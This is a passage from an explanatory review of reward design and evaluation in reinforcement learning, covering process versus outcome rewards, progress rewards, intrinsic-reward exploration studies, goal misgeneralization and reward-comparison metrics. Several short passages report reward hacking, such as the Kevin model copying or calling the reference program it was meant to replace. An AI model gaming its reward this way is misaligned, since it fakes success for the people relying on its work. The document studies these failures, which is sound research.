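advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the correctness reward doesn't favour any of them. This happens 85% of the time if the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, but only 7% of the time if it has a 15.6% chance. DeepSeek's model initially scored 15.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, so it could often find correct answers by luck. After training only on rewards for correctness and format, it scored 77.9%.

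Those rewards judge the result. The alternative is to reward the steps that lead to it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds of learned grader:

- An outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct.
- A process reward model estimates the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the steps before it.

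Early results favoured process rewards. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models that differed only in their supervision, training them on 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Process supervision did better at every scale. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that the process-supervised approach reached 78.2% accuracy on the MATH test set. Outcome supervision was at a particular disadvantage on this dataset because a wrong argument can end in the right answer.

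At first, people labelled the steps by hand, which is expensive. Later researchers estimated the labels by completing each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models trained this way had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard datasets.

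DeepSeek tried process rewards early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons: a step in general reasoning is hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, a learned grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining the grader takes extra resources. In the corridor a step is one move, but a step in a proof could be a line, an equation or an idea. Setlur and colleagues treat each line as a step.

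An outcome reward can encourage shorter reasoning without any definition of a step. Ayoub and colleagues discount the reward for a correct answer by the number of reasoning tokens. If the model succeeds with probability p and its successful answers have an average length of L, its return is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

when γ is close to 1. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time with 1,000 tokens, and another is right 78% of the time with 500. With γ = 0.9999, the shorter and less accurate policy has the higher return, 0.74 against 0.72. With γ = 0.99999, the more accurate one wins, 0.79 against 0.78. In experiments on several mathematics benchmarks, discounting made answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy.

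### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues avoid judging whether a step is correct. They reward the change it makes to the chance of success. Let φ(s) be the probability that a separate model, the prover, reaches the right answer from the partial solution s. Then

progress = φ(next state) − φ(state)

If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5, stays at 0.5 and then falls to 0.1, the three steps earn 0.3, 0 and −0.4. Repeating the question earns nothing, since it doesn't change the prover's chances.

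This formula is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, but the method uses it differently. Ordinary shaping credits a step with its own progress and all later progress, which add up to the final outcome minus φ(state). Since the step cannot change φ(state), this only repeats the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with

the model's own chance of success after the step + α × the step's progress

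The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policies therefore doesn't carry over, and a large α could make the model imitate the prover.

The choice of prover is important. If the model is its own prover, training is the same as with outcome rewards alone. A prover that is too weak or too strong also gives little information, because its chance of success hardly depends on the step. Suppose the model succeeds with probability 0.02 after step A and 0.10 after step B. A prover could be the same model with several attempts, which succeeds if any attempt does:

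| Prover | Chance after A | Chance after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4 attempts | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 100 attempts | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In experiments on mathematics problems with models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The researchers first had to train a verifier to predict progress, using many completions of partial solutions.

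Progress rewards also help with exploration, because a promising first step earns a reward even if the model later makes a mistake. A simple count bonus would help little, since almost every long text is new.

### Wider coverage, less certain meaning

Natural language can describe stepping stones that nobody could write an event function for. With a rubric reward, for example, a language model grades whether an answer meets each criterion on a written list, such as "explains why the key is necessary". A milestone reward is for completing a stage of a long task, such as finding the cause of a software fault. In both cases, the grader determines what satisfies the written condition.

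DeepSeek needed learned graders for general requests, where a program cannot check whether an answer is helpful. To train one, the researchers had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, varying which answer came first because the order could affect the verdict. They kept only pairs with a clear average difference. In the final stage of training, they used rewards based on such preferences in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

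Models can also exploit rewards computed by a program. *Kevin* (2025) trains language models to write fast programs for graphics chips. A small model often earned its reward by copying or calling the reference program that it was supposed to replace. Comparing answers within a group made this worse, because a rare success gets a larger advantage. If one answer in 16 earns a reward of 1 by cheating and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct.

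A stronger model still left the most important operations to an existing library. The researchers could close this loophole with one new rule, which gave 0 to any answer that called the library's functions. A learned grader has no such rule to edit and may need retraining instead.

Some recent methods use formal checks for individual steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned process rewards bring back the opacity and opportunities for cheating that programmatic outcome checks had removed. Its method checks each step against the declared input and output types of the operation used. This requires no labelled steps, but it can confirm that a step returns a number without showing that the number is correct.

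*LeanPRM* (2026) combines formal and natural language. It uses Lean, a formal language for mathematical proofs, to label individual steps, then trains a verifier on these labels to read proofs in ordinary language. The verifier can judge proofs that nobody has translated into Lean, but its verdicts are predictions and lack the certainty of a formal check.

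## What does a score fail to show about what was learned?

Researchers usually judge a stepping stone by the score of the agent that trained with it, whether the stepping stone came from a formal specification, a search or a language model. Suppose two agents have trained in the corridor and both score 0.43, the highest possible return. One has learned to look for the key and then go to the goal. The other has memorised "three left, six right". Both make the same nine moves, so nobody watching them in this corridor could tell which is which.

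If the designer moves the key to cell 4, the first agent gets it in one step, reaches the goal in two more, and scores 0.9², or 0.81. The second agent still walks to the left wall, picks up the key on its way back, and scores 0.43 again.

Many policies share the same score. In the original corridor, an agent that fetches the key and then stops scores 0, just like one that never fetches it. A policy is also only part of what an agent learns. Two agents that move the same way may have different value estimates, or make different predictions about places they no longer visit.

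### Finding a reward and learning to return to it

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, measured more than the score when they compared PPO without a bonus to PPO with each of four intrinsic rewards: a count bonus, the intrinsic curiosity module, a maximum-entropy bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, and DIAYN. DIAYN rewards an agent for practising skills that a second network can tell apart by the states they reach. Because this reward can conflict with the task, the researchers trained the DIAYN agents on it alone for 25 million frames and then on the task for 15 million.

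The tests used four MiniGrid tasks, with five training runs of 40 million frames for each method. Besides the return, the researchers recorded how many different observations and positions each agent visited, how random its choice of actions was, and when it reached its first, second and third reward.

In one set of tests, the agents received a code for the type, colour and status of each object nearby. With these grid observations, the count bonus gave the best return on all four tasks. The table shows the average number of frames before the first and third rewards on DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door:

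| Method | First reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 496,000 | 783,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 595,000 | 3,301,000 |
| Curiosity module | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 |
| No bonus | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 |
| DIAYN, after its first phase | 2,087,000 | 2,517,000 |

The maximum-entropy agents found the first reward in about half as many frames as the curious agents but took twice as many to reach the third. Kayal and colleagues conclude that a method can be good at finding a reward without helping the agent learn to return to it. The evidence for this pair is weak, though, because the standard deviation of the 3.3 million frames is 3.1 million.

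The ranking by coverage was different again. After both phases, the DIAYN agents had visited the most observations and positions on three of the four tasks, but they generally had the lowest return. An agent can visit many positions without learning the order in which to reach the key, the door and the goal.

The ranking changed when the agents received images instead. The count bonus, which now used a hash to assign each image to one of a limited number of codes, did poorly on most tasks. Maximum entropy, which rewards random actions, was slightly ahead on DoorKey and the FourRooms maze. The researchers suggest that the hash missed the features that mattered, while maximum entropy depends less on how the agent represents what it sees.

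On DoorKey, agents with the hashed count bonus took an average of 144,000 frames to reach the reward three times, but they still did poorly after 40 million frames. So the time to the first few rewards can be as misleading as the final score.

Factors other than the images also contributed to the change in ranking. The researchers reused the settings from the grid tests, and DoorKey was 16 × 16 in the grid tests but 8 × 8 in the image tests. Some averages also depend largely on a single run. In FourRooms, DIAYN's first phase found the goal after an average of 2,089 frames with grid observations and 3.3 million with images. The image average has a standard deviation of 7.3 million, which is what one run of about 16 million frames and four very short ones would give.

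### Comparing the evidence that agents collect

Counting visited states treats every new state as equally informative. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, instead compare policies by what their experience reveals about the environment. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

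- Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank.
- Play keeps the display active. It shows a digit that the agent controls with a button and a colour that is random.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes, and it already has the rule that produces the digits and colours.

Each possible delay is a possible "world", and so is an alarm that never rings. A policy π explores at least as well as another policy ρ if someone could use π's history to produce a convincing imitation of ρ's. The error of the best imitation is

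error = min over G of max over worlds w of distance[G(history of π in w), history of ρ in w]

Here G is a procedure, possibly random, that turns one history into another without any information about which world is the real one. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For every fixed length of ρ's history, we must be able to make the error as small as we like by running π for long enough.

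If someone uses the imitation instead of ρ's real history to make a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, their expected payoff falls by at most the error this criterion measures.

A procedure can imitate play from an inspecting agent's history by copying the alarm signals and generating digits and colours by the known rule. The reverse, imitating inspection from a playing agent's history, is impossible. If the alarm has been silent for 1,000 steps, a playing agent has the same history whether the alarm rings later or never rings. Any procedure for guessing the result of the inspection is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of those two worlds. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

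Three familiar kinds of intrinsic reward nevertheless favour play:

- **Counts:** After inspection, almost every observation is a zero, while the active display keeps producing less common ones. For every horizon of at least 64 steps, all the best policies under the count bonus skip inspection.
- **Surprise:** Both first moves have an expected surprise of 2 bits. After that, the random colour gives a playing agent another bit every time the display updates, while the blank display gives an inspecting agent none.
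- **Empowerment:** The button gives a playing agent 1 bit of control over the display. After inspection it has no effect.

The display is a noisy television that the agent fully understands and still prefers to watch. Viteri and colleagues also built small environments for three other objectives, including DIAYN's. In those too, the best policies sometimes or always did not take an action that would have revealed an unknown fact.

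Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better. All four that the researchers studied favour inspection for every γ below 1. A second environment separates them. It has four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent can learn all four at once or only three, one at a time. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

| Reward for each change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
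|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The last two rewards favour learning less in smaller steps.

With information gain or the squared measure, a strictly better explorer is guaranteed a higher total reward without discounting if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a positive probability. The alarm has infinitely many worlds, and there the guarantee fails. Under the researchers' assumptions about the delay, both modes eventually yield a total of 2 bits. After ten silent alarm signals, a playing agent puts the chance of a later ring at about 0.1%, so it expects to learn almost nothing more. The criterion, however, also counts the worlds where the alarm rings much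 later. With discounting, inspection scores higher because it gives part of the information immediately.

The researchers also define a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, but no general algorithm can compute it. A simplified version for three-step plans had a lower error than the squared measure in 18 of 22 small sets of worlds. An earlier benchmark showed no wins over the squared measure, and the researchers do not claim that their score is better in general.

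All these results concern the exact best policies under each objective. A real agent with a count bonus might try inspection many times before it settles on play, and its training history would then contain the answer. An agent trained on information gain might never find its best policy.

The criterion also cannot distinguish between the two agents in the original corridor. They produce identical histories, so each can imitate the other perfectly. The criterion measures the evidence an agent collects, not what the agent learns from it.

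### Equal scores, different goals

To find out what an agent learned, the designer has to change the environment in a way that separates the possibilities. A third corridor agent shows why one change may not be enough. It has learned to go to cell 0 and then to cell 6, from wherever it starts:

| What the agent learned | Original corridor | Key in cell 4 | Start in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key, then go to the goal | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
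| Go to cell 0, then to cell 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Three left, six right | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |

Moving the key shows that the second agent was not looking for it, and changing the starting position shows that the third agent had learned only a route.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use "goal misgeneralization" to describe an agent that remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. The agent that heads for cell 0 is an example. An agent that has only memorised a route, by contrast, fails because it lacks capability. The researchers' best-known example of goal misgeneralization is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When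 the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Here too, a test score can mislead about whether an agent learned to look for coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A simple program that only cycled through rightward moves got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

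More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner, however, agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

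In the experiment most relevant to stepping stones, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake, without any bonus for keys. The researchers suggest that this happened partly because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests. A bonus for keys might well strengthen the habit, although they did not test one.

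Even one agent can contain two different goals. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a separate network that estimated values. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of a level, it kept running right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet its value estimates were highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the value network had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

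The researchers also tried to detect such failures formally. They calculated how likely a path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, and how likely it would be under an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong place had a goal. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the formal definition requires the agent to earn a "low" reward but does not specify what counts as low.

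In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why average scores don't reveal the problem. Suppose the key is in cell 0 in 99% of training corridors and in cell 4 in the rest. An agent that always goes to cell 0 first averages 0.430, compared with 0.434 for one that looks for the key. Training could easily stop before making such a small improvement. But in the rare corridors, the first agent's return is 0.38 below the best possible return, a gap called regret.

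As a remedy, they look for the levels with the highest regret and train on those. They prove that an agent whose worst regret is close to the minimum cannot fail badly in any level that the training method can generate. In grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on random levels, but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that the designer can generate them.

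### Comparing rewards directly

If the reward was learned, a bad score may come from the reward or from the agent's failure to maximize it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good score can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent chooses A, so the learned reward looks correct. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the worst outcome for the user.

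Their method, EPIC, compares two reward functions without training an agent. It first removes any difference due to potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

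The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and a correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1.

A small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by maximizing the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues also found that the distance predicted the success of trained policies. But the limit can be very loose. For 12 states and 2 actions, as in the corridor, it allows a loss of up to about 46,000 times the distance, multiplied by the size of the reward.

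EPIC ignores which transitions are possible, so its results still apply if the environment changes. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in the reward's training data, where the reward may be inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the environment's transitions into account. One version of their method replaces the reward with

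E[R(s, a, S′) − V_π(s) + γV_π(S′)], where S′ is the next state after action a

If π is the best policy in the corridor, this gives 0 for a step left from the start and −0.08 for a step right. The method then scales the adjusted rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss from maximizing one reward instead of the other. They also show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies, not just the best ones.

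Comparing rewards can reveal a difference that the score misses, as with a fixed bonus for the key. The best policies in the corridor score 0.43 on the task with or without the bonus. But the bonus ranks fetching the key and stopping above never fetching it, which the task's own reward does not. Two rewards have a STARC distance of 0 only if they rank all policies the same way, so STARC would detect the difference. It would not separate the three corridor agents, though, because they could all have trained on the same reward.

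### Judging agents without the task's reward

Some agents have no task reward to judge them by. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) tested whether other measures could replace task reward. The researchers recorded 2.1 billion steps from 26 combinations of agent and environment, with up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft. The agents included PPO, two kinds of curious agent, one that acted at random and one that did nothing.

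For each combination, the researchers calculated the task reward and how much the agent's behaviour resembled human play. They measured the resemblance by reducing each screen to an 8 × 8 image and dividing the number of images that the agent and the human players had in common by the number that either had encountered. They also calculated three intrinsic measures, which correlated with the other two as follows:

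| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (variety of screens) | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 1 | 0.67 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the task reward barely distinguished the weaker agents. PPO and the random agent earned the same tiny average reward, and a curious agent trained without the task reward earned none. Yet the curious agent encountered a wider variety of screens than either, and its empowerment was about twice the random agent's.

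Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic measures over task rewards for developing agents that behave like people, but their evidence is limited. Human similarity depends only on which screens an agent encounters, so by design it is closely related to the variety of those screens. The agent that did nothing scored lowest on every measure, which probably raises all the correlations. The researchers also lacked the instructions given to the human players. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy, which they attribute to its random camera movements.

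### Why scores remain useful

Each of these alternatives can rank a poor agent first. Coverage favoured DIAYN, and variety of screens favoured random camera movements in Minecraft. A task score differs because it measures what the user wants. A user who needs the agent to reach the corridor's goal may not care whether it understands keys, and skipping inspection does no harm if the user will never have to act on the alarm.

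Scores also make different methods comparable. Ali Taïga and colleagues could show that novelty bonuses gave no overall advantage across 60 Atari games because each game's score was defined independently of the methods. If researchers could choose among coverage, entropy and information gain after seeing the results, they could make almost any method look successful.

The corridor agents are no argument against scores as such, since 0.81 against 0.43 is also a difference in score. The weakness was in measuring it in only one corridor. A designer can move the key and run the trained agents again without any further training. Other questions need a different measure:

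| Question | Test | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent do the task? | Return over several training runs | the task's reward |
| Can it get back to a reward it has found? | Time to the first and third rewards | a record of training |
| How much of the environment has it reached? | Coverage | a definition of "different" states |
| Has it collected evidence that other policies would reveal? | Imitating their histories | a set of possible worlds |
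| Is it pursuing the intended goal? | Return after moving the key, compared with a simple baseline | environments where other goals lead elsewhere |
| Has it learned more than a route? | Return from a new starting point | control over the start |
| Does an added reward change the task? | STARC distance | both rewards and the transition probabilities |
| Can other agents use a learned reward? | Training new agents on it, as Zheng and colleagues did | new agents or changed controls |
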